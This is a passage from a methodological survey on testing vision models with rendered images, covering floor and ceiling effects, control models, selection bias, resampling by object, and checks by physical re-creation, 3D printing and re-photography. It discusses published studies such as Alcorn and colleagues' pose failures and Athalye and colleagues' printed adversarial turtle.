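Percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, and this alone can create or hide an interaction. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of methods for data collected over time, gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes. One group's average rises from 20% to 80%, while the other starts at 70%. The same 60-point rise would put the second group at an impossible 130%, whereas the same change in log-odds would put it at about 97%.

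The same thing happens in reverse when scores fall. If a change lowers scores on photographs by 60 points, scores on renders that start at 50% cannot fall as far. Rendering would then appear to protect the model. Very easy tests have the opposite problem, because scores can be near 100% in two conditions that differ in difficulty.

Log-odds help only up to a point. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, and near those ends a few answers can change them a lot. In a two-choice test, guessing gives a floor of 50%, but the ordinary formula assumes a floor of 0%. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) also cautions economists that converting averages to log-odds, or transforming them in a similar way, does not fully solve the problem.

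### A second model as the control

Some changed scenes are hard to photograph, such as a fire engine lying on its roof. A tester may then compare two models instead, subtracting a control model's drop from that of the suspect model. If the suspect falls from 80% to 50% on renders and the control from 75% to 65%, the suspect loses an extra 20 points. In the notation above, with S for the suspect and C for the control, the subtraction gives

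(b_S − b_C) + (d_S − d_C)

The comparison removes each model's own rendering gap, even if the two gaps differ. It also removes any difficulty that affects both models equally, such as a hidden handle or a badly scanned surface. But the remaining 20 points measure a shortcut only if the control model doesn't use that shortcut and otherwise responds to the change as the suspected model does.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) sets out these conditions for language models that forecast events. The aim is to measure how much a model's score benefits from training text that already described the outcome. The control is a model that cannot have seen the outcomes. It can be less capable than the tested model, because constant differences cancel, but its performance must change between the two periods by the same amount as the tested model's would without leakage. If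 the control is too weak to show the normal change, the benefit from leakage looks larger than it is.

A weak vision model would cause the same problem. If it recognises only 12% of the ordinary renders, it can lose at most 12 points. If the suspect model loses 30, the comparison will leave at least 18 points unexplained, even if the change confuses both models equally.

If a shortcut also raises accuracy on the control, the comparison understates its effect. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compare a language model's accuracy on published test questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions, to detect an advantage from having seen the originals. When they trained four models on published questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so the comparison could detect only the difference of about 6 points.

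Two classifiers trained on ImageNet have probably learned many of the same cues, so they make poor controls for each other. A better control would be a twin of the tested classifier, trained on the same photographs but with the suspected cue made useless, much as Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues did for texture. But this training may also change how the twin responds to other features. A network trained on repainted pictures could be better with odd-looking images in general, including flawed renders, and the tester would mistake this for the effect of removing the texture shortcut.

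### PUG's table of factors

The PUG paper has a table that can be used to try these comparisons. The table is now mainly of historical interest, since it dates from 2023 and covers models from then or earlier. One of the paper's datasets, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 Unreal Engine renders of 724 three-dimensional objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Bordes and colleagues changed one factor at a time and reported each model's average accuracy over all settings of that factor.

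The table below compares renders with the camera turned sideways to renders with varied light brightness. The two drops in accuracy are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Camera turned (%) | Light varied (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 52.3 | 4.3 | 48.0 | 3.19 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 6.1 | 39.5 | 2.56 |
| Swin | 56.0 | 19.1 | 36.9 | 1.68 |
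| ViT-B | 37.5 | 4.1 | 33.4 | 2.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.1 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 1.36 |

Every score comes from renders, so a constant rendering gap cancels within each row. But comparing the rows brings back the problem of scale. Swin loses 3.5 more points than ViT-B, so it looks more sensitive to light when the loss is measured in points. In log-odds, ViT-B loses far more, because it began with only 37.5 points and lost nearly all of them. If we used one of these networks as the control for the other, which one looked faulty would depend on the scale we chose.

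CLIP and DINOv2 are easier to compare because CLIP starts higher and ends lower, so its drop is larger on any scale. But the larger drop is only weak evidence about the cause, because some of the light settings may have been too dark for anyone to recognise the object. ViT-B's light score is also so low that a further fall from 4.1% to 2% would add 0.74 to its drop in log-odds but only about 2 percentage points to its drop in accuracy.

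Bordes and colleagues list each model's accuracy on ImageNet's photographs alongside its scores on renders. Swin gets 83.6% on the photographs and 56.0% on renders with the camera turned. But the photographs show different objects from the renders, and nobody varied their lighting in a controlled way. The table therefore doesn't provide b or d, or show how much accuracy these models would lose under a real lamp.

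### When the gap is not constant

The rendering gap seems to differ between models, so testers probably can't measure it once and add it back to every rendered score. In Common-O, the shared-objects test by Ross and colleagues, renders were generally harder than photographs, but the difference was smaller for models that did poorly overall, such as DeepSeek-VL2 and PerceptionLM.

Part of this is a floor effect. The smaller PerceptionLM model answered only 1.04% of all examples correctly, and about 45% of the examples were photographs. Even if all its correct answers had been on photographs, it would have scored 2.3% on photographs and 0% on renders, a gap of only 2.3 points. For Llama 3.2, which scored 5.07% overall, the largest possible gap is about 11 points. GPT-4o scored 35.1%, which left much more room for a gap. The results are good evidence against a gap that is constant in points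 across models, but the gap could still be similar in log-odds. The photographs and renders also showed different objects and backgrounds, which may explain part of the difference.

Comparing one model's scores on different renders cancels that model's rendering gap, even if other models have larger or smaller gaps. But unequal gaps make it risky to correct one model's score with another model's gap. They also make it harder to believe that two models would react equally to the same flawed render, as the control-model comparison requires.

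A related mistake is to compare overall scores on Ross and colleagues' easier and harder test sets. The harder set has 8 to 16 objects per scene instead of 3 to 7, and no model scored above about 1% on it. But it consists entirely of renders, while nearly half of the easier set is photographs, so the comparison mixes the effect of more objects with the effect of more renders. To isolate the effect of the extra objects, we would have to compare the harder set with only the rendered part of the easier one.

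The rendering gap can also grow with the factor itself. For example, a scanned mug's stored reflections may look increasingly wrong as the lamp gets harsher. The rendering error is then part of d, and comparing renders with renders removes none of it.

### Objects chosen because the model recognised them

Testers often keep only objects that a model recognises in an ordinary pose, since a drop from a very low score would mean little. This selection can produce an apparent drop even when pose has no effect. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of recognising any render, whatever the object or pose. The tester renders 100 objects upright, keeps the 80 or so that the classifier gets right, and uses those same renders as the baseline, which is therefore 100%. Rotated renders of the kept objects score about 80%, so rotation seems to lower accuracy by 20 points. New upright renders of those objects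 would also score about 80%, so using them as the baseline would remove the apparent drop.

Abbas and Deny kept an object only if ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of its renders within 10° of upright, then used the same renders as the baseline. This reuse could bias the baseline upward, but probably only slightly compared with the average drop of 29.5%. Each object had about 99 of these renders, so one lucky recognition could not have mattered much, although renders only two degrees apart are nearly the same picture. The rule also excluded objects that the renderer reproduced badly, so the high baseline scores don't show that networks have little trouble with renders in general.

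Ollikka and colleagues chose their objects with EfficientNet and then left it out of the comparison. This removes the most direct bias, but some remains because the other networks tended to make the same mistakes as EfficientNet. They also tested the five networks on objects turned only 10° from upright. The scores ranged from 91.1% to 100%, so the high upright scores were not just due to a few lucky pictures.

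Selection can have large effects on photographs too. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs meant to reproduce ImageNet. Models did 11 to 14% worse on it, even after researchers controlled for image quality, as measured by human judgements. When Engstrom and colleagues measured image quality again and corrected for statistical bias in the original comparison, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

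The same bias can arise if we try to solve the scale problem by choosing renders and photographs with equal baseline scores. If renders usually score lower, those that match the photographs will include some that scored well by luck, and their scores will tend to fall in the next test. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that, in health research, matching groups on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

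The remedy is to choose the objects with one set of renders and measure the baseline on another set, rendered from slightly different camera positions. Sarkar similarly finds a model's faults on 5,000 images and measures its final accuracy on a different 5,000.

### Counting objects and using placebos

Thousands of renders can also make a result look more certain than it is. Abbas and Deny's main dataset has 27,540 images but only 17 objects, about 1,620 images of each. If a network has trouble with one particular jeep, it may fail on hundreds of those pictures together. A standard formula for grouped data estimates how many independent images the set is worth:

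N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here N is the number of images, m is the number per object, and r is the correlation between results for the same object. With r at only 0.1, the 27,540 images provide about as much information as 169 independent ones.

A better method is to resample by object. The tester draws 17 objects at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the images of each drawn object, both ordinary and changed. The tester calculates the drop for that draw, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Zhang and Stadie use the same kind of resampling for forecasting questions. With only 17 objects, the interval is rough, and adding objects would help more than adding angles. If the claim is about a training method, not one finished network, the tester needs several training runs. Opoku and Banahene trained each version of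 their small test models with ten random seeds and counted each run as one observation.

Placebo changes, such as swapping one ordinary mug glaze for another, also help. Subtracting the performance drop they cause removes the model's general sensitivity to altered renders, but only if rendering artifacts from the placebo and the tested change hurt performance by similar amounts.

Opoku and Banahene have a way to state that condition openly. They use private test questions as controls and allow for a mismatch ρ between these and the public ones. Adapted to renders, with the drop from the tested factor between L₁ and U₁ and the drop from the placebo between L₂ and U₂, the range for the remaining effect is

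L₁ − U₂ − ρ to U₁ − L₂ + ρ

Suppose that new textures lower the score by 25 to 35 points and new glazes lower it by 2 to 8. With a mismatch of up to 5 points, the remaining effect is between 12 and 38 points. The range would include zero only if the mismatch reached at least 17 points. Opoku and Banahene chose which values of ρ to report before they saw the results, so that they could not pick a convenient one afterwards.

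A placebo change, such as a different tabletop, cannot reveal a rendering flaw that appears only when the tested factor changes. For example, if a scanned mug has highlights stored in its surface, they will stay in place when the lamp moves, but changing the tabletop will not expose the error. To check for it, the tester has to photograph a real mug with the lamp in different positions.

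## Do failures found on renders recur when the same scene is photographed?

Physical re-creation means rebuilding a rendered scene with real or fabricated objects and photographing it. A failure that recurs in the photograph probably isn't due to the render's artificial look. If the failure disappears, a flaw in the render may have caused it, or an object in the physical scene may be slightly misplaced.

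Researchers can also start from a photograph that a classifier got wrong and render the same scene. This shows whether renders reproduce known failures, but not how many failures found on renders would recur in photographs.

### From render to photograph

Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real studio room with eight objects, including the mug from their other experiments. They had already made a virtual copy of the room, taking its shape and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a high-resolution panorama. They also adjusted the virtual objects' surfaces by hand, because ordinary scanning doesn't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is.

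Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in a range of realistic positions and orientations and ran ResNet-18 on the renders. For each object, they picked five renders that the model classified correctly and five that it misclassified, which gave them 80 scenes to rebuild. They placed the real object roughly in position, then refined the placement with a phone app they had written for this. The app overlaid a translucent copy of the render, or only its edges, on the live camera view. When the overlay lined up with the object, they took the photograph with a handheld iPhone.

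ResNet-18 was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of the pairs (about 68 of 80). Agreement tended to be higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metallic ones, such as the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise materials might improve the metallic objects. Metal also reflects its surroundings, so any error in the virtual room can appear on the rendered object. The differences between objects are uncertain, though, because each object had only ten photographs and a single one changes its agreement by ten points.

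The classifier mostly treated the real mug like the rendered one, so the mug's low score on a white background may be due to this particular mug being hard to recognise rather than to a poor scan. The same goes for the bowl. The room test can't settle this because it used equal numbers of successes and failures, so it doesn't show how often the classifier recognises the real mug overall.

The test covered only position and orientation, not animal skins or liquids, and used one room with one main object at a time. Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge that fully realistic scenes may need more complexity. The room test also provides little evidence about the 408 backgrounds in the mug experiment, which were panoramas of other places.

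### What 85% agreement means

The overall figure combines two rates that Leclerc and colleagues define separately. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renders whose photographs the classifier also gets right. The negative predictive value is the share of misclassified renders whose photographs it also gets wrong, so this is the rate to use when judging whether failures on renders are real.

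Because half of the chosen renders were failures, overall agreement is the average of the two rates. With an average of 85%, the negative predictive value could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It would be 70% if all 12 disagreements were rendered failures that disappeared in the photograph, and 100% if every rendered failure recurred and all 12 disagreements were rendered successes that became failures in the photograph.

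Some agreement would also occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. If the classifier gets a share q of the photographs right, then pₑ = 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

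With an equal split, this number means that the classifier's accuracy on photographs was 70 points higher for the rebuilt successes than for the rebuilt failures. On the renders, the difference was 100 points, because Leclerc and colleagues had sorted them by whether the classifier was right.

The 80 pairs come from only eight objects, so results for the same object may be correlated. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 91% for agreement and 0.51 to 0.82 for kappa. With a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same object, the pairs would be equivalent to about 42 independent pairs, and the interval for agreement would widen to roughly 71% to 93%.

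Even if 85% of rendered failures and 85% of rendered successes recurred in photographs, a rendered test could miss most real failures. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 renders right. Of the 100 scenes it gets wrong, it also gets 85 wrong when they are photographed. But it also fails on photographs of 135 of the other 900 scenes, or 15%. Testing on renders would find 85 of the 220 real failures, or 39%.

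A rendered image and its matching photograph count as agreeing if ResNet-18 gets both wrong, even if it calls the rendered mug a bucket and the real one a pill bottle. The 85% agreement is good evidence that the renderer didn't cause most of these failures, but it doesn't show whether they came from shortcuts or hard views.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, worked in both directions, though less systematically. They rendered 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street objects, and tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google. The canonical views showed each object upright, turned in steps of 30°, at three distances from the camera. The classifier recognised 83.23% of these renders, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's photographs. When they placed the objects at random angles and positions, the classifier's median accuracy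 across objects was 3.09%.

The first score depends partly on how they chose the objects. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 that looked realistic to people and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. This selection makes a general rendering gap an unlikely explanation for the later failures but, as with Abbas and Deny's objects, provides little evidence about renders in general. They also checked the objects only from the side, so they would have missed a crude underside on a bus.

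Changes other than rotation also contributed to the fall in accuracy from 83.23% to 3.09%. The canonical views showed each object at the centre of a white background, at distances of 4, 6 or 8 units. The random views had a greyish background and different lighting, and the object could be off-centre and anywhere within a 28-unit range of depth, so it could look very small. Accuracy stayed low at all three light levels that Alcorn and colleagues tried, but distance clearly mattered, because most correct answers came from objects near the camera.

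In a further experiment, Alcorn and colleagues separated these factors by starting from random poses that the classifier had got right and changing one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Typical failure rate (%) | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
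| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69 | 10.31° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83 | 8.02° |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 81 | 9.17° |

Changing the distance caused almost as many errors as tipping the object over. The failure rates probably overstate how fragile the classifier is on ordinary views, because every starting pose was one of the few random poses it classified correctly. When Inception-v3 was right on a random pose, its typical confidence was only 0.41.

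The classifier's wrong answers varied widely, which suggests that difficult views caused them more than any single misleading cue did. Across the 30 objects and all the random poses, the classifier used 990 of its 1,000 possible labels. Even counting only errors with a confidence above 0.7, it gave a typical object 240 different wrong labels. Some errors could still come from shortcuts that operate only in certain poses, which this count would not reveal.

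### From photograph to render

To compare photographs with renders, Alcorn and colleagues collected web photographs of 17 other objects for which they had exact 3D models, such as a 2014 Mercedes coupé. They erased the object from each photograph, filled the hole with matching background, and rendered the 3D model in nearly the same place and pose. Inception-v3's top label was the same for the photograph and the render in 40 of the resulting 56 pairs (71.43%).

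That figure isn't directly comparable with the 85% from the studio room. Two pictures are less likely to get the same label out of 1,000 by chance than to be both right or both wrong. But both pictures in a pair had nearly the same background, which may have led to the same label twice. Classifying the background with the object erased would have tested for this. The 17 objects also weren't among the 30 in the main experiment, and Alcorn and colleagues used a different renderer for them, so the 71.43% is weak evidence about the images that produced the 3.09%.

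Alcorn and colleagues then collected web photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of the 30 main objects, and rendered the objects in the same poses. When the photograph looked unusual, the classifier also failed on 98.3% of the renders. When it looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the classifier recognised about 45% of the renders. They conclude that their renders are highly realistic and that the troublesome poses exist in the real world.

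The 98.3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not re-create any photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly. The classifier fails on nearly all random poses, so it might have failed on almost any unusual render, whether or not it had failed on the matching photograph. Their other results give a rough idea of the failure rates to expect.

| Type of view | Renders that failed when the photograph had failed (%) | Failures on renders in general (%) |
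|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary | about 55 | 16.8 |

A failed photograph roughly triples the expected failure rate for ordinary views but hardly raises it for unusual ones. The result for ordinary views, though less impressive, may therefore be better evidence that the photographs and renders share a cause. These comparisons are rough because the general rates come from renders with plain backgrounds, while the re-created scenes had real ones. Web photographs of unusual views are also probably less extreme than random poses, so the true comparison rate for them may be below 96.9%. Alcorn and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 photographs they counted as unusual, or whether they sorted them before seeing the results.

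The 45% also doesn't prove that renders are easier than photographs, because Alcorn and colleagues had chosen only photographs that the classifier got wrong.

Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet, an older network. But AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses of these objects wrong anyway. Their test of YOLOv3, a program that finds and labels objects in pictures, is a better comparison because it included poses that Inception-v3 had got right. On 13 of the objects, YOLOv3 recognised 81.03% of those poses but only 24.5% of the ones Inception-v3 had got wrong. This difference shows that the two models tend to fail on the same poses.

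Alcorn and colleagues also filmed four real objects (a mobile phone, jeans, a street sign and an umbrella) and picked out frames that Inception-v3 misclassified, although the model had recognised the same objects in canonical poses. The videos show that such failures happen without a renderer, but not how often.

### Small errors in placement

Some of the 15% disagreement in the studio room may come from placement and camera differences, since nobody can put a real mug exactly where the rendered one stood. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, a sideways shift of two pixels was typically enough to cause an error, and a person holding a phone could easily be off by more than that.

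A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the renderer is perfect, and that in each scene the classifier gives its usual result, right or wrong, 92% of the time when the object or camera moves slightly. The render and the photograph then agree if both give the usual result or both give the unusual one:

0.92² + 0.08² = 0.85

So a perfect renderer could also have produced 85% agreement. Without repeated photographs, we can't tell how close the studio renders came to the best possible result. The choice of scenes could instead have raised the figure. Leclerc and colleagues don't say how they picked the five successes and five failures for each object. If they favoured confident answers, small shifts would have changed those answers less often than typical ones.

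Better equipment can reduce the errors that come from rendering. In *Physical Scans*, Koch, Piadyk and colleagues (2021) developed a scanner and a renderer together and matched photographs of a complicated calibration object almost pixel for pixel. They knew the object's material properties in advance, whereas a tester working with an ordinary hammer would not know the hammer's.

### A sound way to re-create scenes

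The tester should write down a rule for choosing scenes before seeing any photographs. To learn what share of rendered failures are real, the tester should draw one random sample of scenes from the failures and another from the successes. Choosing the most striking failures would bias the result, and leaving out the successes would repeat the problem with the 98.3%.

To measure the effect of a factor, the tester should pick scenes by the level of that factor, regardless of the classifier's results on the renders. For example, the tester could photograph the same mug upright and on its side in the same spot. These photographs fill in the two photograph cells of the four-cell comparison, so the tester can calculate the interaction. The five-and-five design can't do this because it sorts scenes by outcome.

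Each scene needs several photographs. With the camera fixed on a tripod, the tester can take one picture at the best alignment and eight more with the object moved by a few millimetres or turned by a few degrees. The tester should then render the same nine variations. If the classifier fails on all nine renders and eight of the nine photographs, the failure is stable. If it fails on five of nine in each, the scene is borderline, and a single render and photograph would have agreed or disagreed largely by luck. Taking the scene apart and rebuilding it on another day shows how much the setup itself adds to the variation.

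The person who arranges the objects should not know which renders failed, because they might unintentionally keep adjusting those scenes until the model fails again. The tester should also record which wrong label the model gives each image, since the same wrong label on the render and the photograph is better evidence of a shortcut than two unrelated ones.

A larger sample would help too. With forty rendered failures, as in the studio room, a negative predictive value of 85% has an interval of about 71% to 93%, even if all forty are independent. A toy or printed copy can replace a scene that is too large or dangerous to build, but it may look different enough to affect whether the failure recurs.

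### Newer models and deliberately difficult viewpoints

ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 are old classifiers, and few studies seem to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on physical re-creations. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of general-purpose vision models, documents that viewpoint still causes problems for more recent systems.

The 85% might not hold for a stronger model. Suppose an old classifier fails on 420 of 1,000 renders, 400 because the scene is difficult and 20 because of rendering flaws. About 95% of its failures would recur in photographs. If a newer model fails on only 20 of the difficult scenes but on the same 20 flawed renders, only half of its failures would recur. The newer model may also be less affected by the flaws, so finding its actual recurrence rate requires photographing the scenes.

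Another line of work searches for difficult viewpoints automatically. It includes ViewFool, a method for finding camera angles that mislead a classifier, and later training methods that use such angles to make classifiers more reliable. One of these, described in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), renders objects with a neural radiance field. This is a small network that learns from many photographs what colour and density each point in space has when seen from each direction. The colour of an image point is then a sum over samples along the camera's line of sight:

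C = Σ Tₘ αₘ cₘ

Here cₘ is the colour at sample m, αₘ is the opacity there, and Tₘ is the share of light that passes the nearer samples. Training the network reduces the squared difference between its rendered pixels and those of the photographs.

The renders are fitted to photographs, so they should look realistic near the photographed angles. Between or beyond those angles, the network has to interpolate or extrapolate. A search for the views that a classifier handles worst may land on these less reliable renders, because a badly reconstructed surface can lower the classifier's score as much as a difficult angle can. Failures found by such a search therefore need physical checks even more than failures found by random sampling.

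Some of the material for a modern test already exists. Sudhakar (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap Using Digital Twins*, photographed household objects and built a matching synthetic dataset to study which rendering flaws matter when models train on synthetic images. *Digital Twin Catalog* (2025) provides highly detailed 3D copies of real objects, with photographs, object outlines and lighting measurements. A tester could render those copies under the recorded light and run a current model on both the renders and the photographs, though testing a new pose would still require the physical object.

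## Do 3D printing and re-photography add a shift of their own?

Some renders are hard to match with a photograph of a real object, such as a teapot with elephant skin or a fire engine lying on its roof. Testers can instead 3D-print the object and photograph it, or photograph the render itself on a screen or on paper. Both methods use a real camera, but they also alter the picture, sometimes drastically. In one collection of re-photographed paper prints, classifiers' average accuracy was less than half their average on the original pictures.

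### What each step changes

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from the same mesh the renderer uses, either by melting plastic thread or by fusing powder with a laser. The mesh may need repairs first, because a renderer can draw a wall with no thickness but a printer can't make one. The layers leave fine ridges that catch light from the side. The plastic has its own gloss, so a rendered steel pan becomes a dull or slightly shiny plastic one. The printer may not match all the render's colours.

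Large objects, such as fire engines, have to be printed at a reduced scale. When a camera is close to a toy-sized fire engine, only a narrow range of distances is in focus, so the front may be sharp and the back blurred. The camera also adds noise and automatically adjusts brightness and colour.

Photographing a render on a screen or on paper replaces less of the artificial picture.

| What the tester photographs | Shape and surface colours | Light and shadows | Camera |
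|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the render itself) | 3D model | Calculated | Simulated |
| The render on a screen or paper | 3D model | Calculated | Real |
| A 3D print | 3D model, altered by the printer | Real | Real |
| The original object | Real | Real | Real |

A 3D print can therefore reproduce errors in the scan. For example, a colour printer will print the highlight stored in a mug's scan onto the plastic. If a model fails on both the render and the print, the scan could still be the cause. Re-photography rules out even less. It mainly excludes the possibility that the model failed because the render's pixels were unnaturally clean.

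Screens also leave traces in photographs, such as moiré, the wavy bands that appear when a screen's pixel grid interferes with the grid on the camera's sensor. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a network that distinguished re-photographed pictures from originals correctly on 445 of 450 test images. The few re-photographed pictures it missed came from high-end OLED displays photographed almost head-on, which produce little moiré. If one network can learn to detect these traces, they may affect another network's answers.

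A failure that disappears after printing is also ambiguous, because the printer may have removed the detail that caused it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes changes to pictures that made a classifier fail but were too slight for people to notice. When the method for making these changes didn't account for printing, the printer's distortions destroyed them, and the classifier was right again. A large change, such as a new pose, should survive printing much better than a fine surface pattern.

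### The printed turtle and baseball

The best-known fabrication experiment, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). It tested whether a colour pattern designed on a computer to fool a classifier would still work on a solid object. Earlier researchers had fooled classifiers with altered pictures printed on paper and photographed roughly head-on, but such patterns often stopped working when the viewpoint changed.

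Athalye and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that produced a chosen wrong label on average over many simulated pictures, which varied in viewpoint, distance, brightness, noise and colour. A pattern that works only from one angle or in one exact shade does badly on this average, so the search favours patterns that tolerate variation. A photograph of the printed object is roughly one more variation of the same kind. The simulation included colour errors because the printer's colours varied from one print to the next.

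Athalye and colleagues also printed a turtle and a baseball in their ordinary colours. Inception-v3, the classifier that Alcorn and colleagues also tested, recognised these unaltered prints in every photograph. Without this control, the plastic, the printer's colours or the camera might have explained the failures. Athalye's team then took 100 photographs of each altered object from many viewpoints.

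| Altered object | Chosen wrong label | Photographs given that label (%) | Other wrong labels (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Compared with the unaltered prints, accuracy fell by 98 points for the turtle and 90 for the baseball. The wrong answers also suggest that the pattern was the cause. Athalye and colleagues had picked the target labels at random, and many of the other errors were related to those labels, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

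The experiment shows that an effect designed in a simulator can survive printing. But Athalye and colleagues built their patterns to withstand the process. Ordinary rendered failures, such as one on an overturned mug, aren't tuned this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often they survive.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, later printed 20 objects with such patterns and filmed them with a phone. The two classifiers they tested gave the wrong label chosen in advance in about 76% to 92% of the frames, depending on the classifier and the background. Their main results don't include unaltered prints as a control. That would be a serious flaw in a stress test that counts any error, but it matters less here because a printing fault is unlikely to produce the chosen label.

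### Real tools and plastic tools

Newer models also seem to have trouble with printed objects, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025) compared ten real tools with ten 3D-printed objects. A camera on a robot arm took one picture of each from above, and eight vision-language models described it in a few words. The researchers scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches a human-written reference caption.

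Qwen 2.5 VL, the best model on the real tools, scored 1.43 on them but only 0.60 on the printed objects. The other seven models also scored lower on the printed objects. Tavella and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on surface features such as texture and material.

However, the two sets contain different objects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the material from the effect of the object. The real set includes a multimeter, tweezers and two pairs of pliers, while six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts. Only an adjustable wrench, a hammer and a screwdriver appear in both. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling. The plastic may have caused the error, but a steel wing nut might also be hard to recognise from directly above.

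The scores also vary a lot. Qwen's standard deviation was 1.83 on the real tools and 0.71 on the prints, larger than the mean in both cases. With ten objects per set, the 95% interval for Qwen's drop of 0.83 is about −0.5 to 2.2, which includes zero. The drop for another model, BLIP-2, is clearer (from 0.94 to 0.13, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.4), but the choice of objects could still explain it. All eight models described the same twenty objects, so their agreement doesn't count as eight separate confirmations.

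The scoring may also have lowered the prints' results. All ten reference captions for the printed objects begin with "plastic", and one reads "plastic black cast iron pan". A model that wrote "cast iron pan" would have named the object but lost credit for omitting "plastic" and "black". On ROUGE, another score based on matching words, four of the eight models did better on the prints than on the real tools.

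A fairer test would be to print copies of the ten real tools in matching colours and photograph each copy in the same position as its original. Any drop would then come from the material and the printing, though measuring it well would take more than ten tools.

Mathioulakis, Radevski and colleagues (2026) provide closer pairs in *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining*. They printed 100 computer models in white nylon and took about ten photographs of each print as a person turned it by hand. Vision models then had to match each photograph to renders of the right object, which guessing would achieve 1% of the time. DINOv2 succeeded in 61.8% of cases, ResNet-50 in 35.9% and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, in 27.1%.

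These figures also include difficulties unrelated to printing, such as similar shapes and unusual angles. Running the same test on new renders instead of the photographs would show how much of the difficulty comes from the printing and the camera. Mathioulakis and colleagues also reprinted 20 of the objects on a cheaper printer with a different white plastic, which changed their texture and shine. These reprints can be used to check whether a result depends on the printer.

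### Photographs of photographs

Re-photographing ordinary photographs is a good way to measure the shift that reproduction adds, because classifiers handle the originals well and no renderer is involved. To build the ImageNet-ES dataset, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room. They took 202,000 photographs of the screen with different camera settings, with the room lights on and off.

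| Model | Originals (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | Best manual setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 80.1 |
| DINOv2 (largest version) | 94.7 | 84.3 | 94.2 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points. With the best manual setting it lost only about six, so most of the loss came from the exposure, not the screen. The larger, more broadly trained DINOv2 lost much less in both cases.

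Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a picture on a screen doesn't react to light as a solid object does. A screen also produces its own light, so the room's lamps affect it less. They therefore photographed paper-like printed banners for a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which uses both datasets, notes that the second has six lighting conditions and the first has two. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy averaged over 12 models was 90.7% on the original images. With automatic exposure, it was 59.8% on the photographed screen and 34.2% on the photographed prints.

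Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) found in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* that whether prints are much harder for classifiers than screens depends heavily on how the pictures are printed and photographed. They reprinted 20 of the pictures in a small size, typically about 2 cm wide, and a large size, about 13 cm wide, and photographed each size with and without zoom.

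| Set-up (same 20 pictures) | Automatic exposure (%) | Best fixed manual setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4 | 51.5 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.3 |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy by 32 points, while zooming in on the small print raised it by only 7. The zoomed photographs of small prints typically had more pixels than the original pictures, so low camera resolution can't explain most of the loss. More likely, the detail was lost in printing, because the printer mixes each shade from several dots and the small prints had only about one dot per original pixel.

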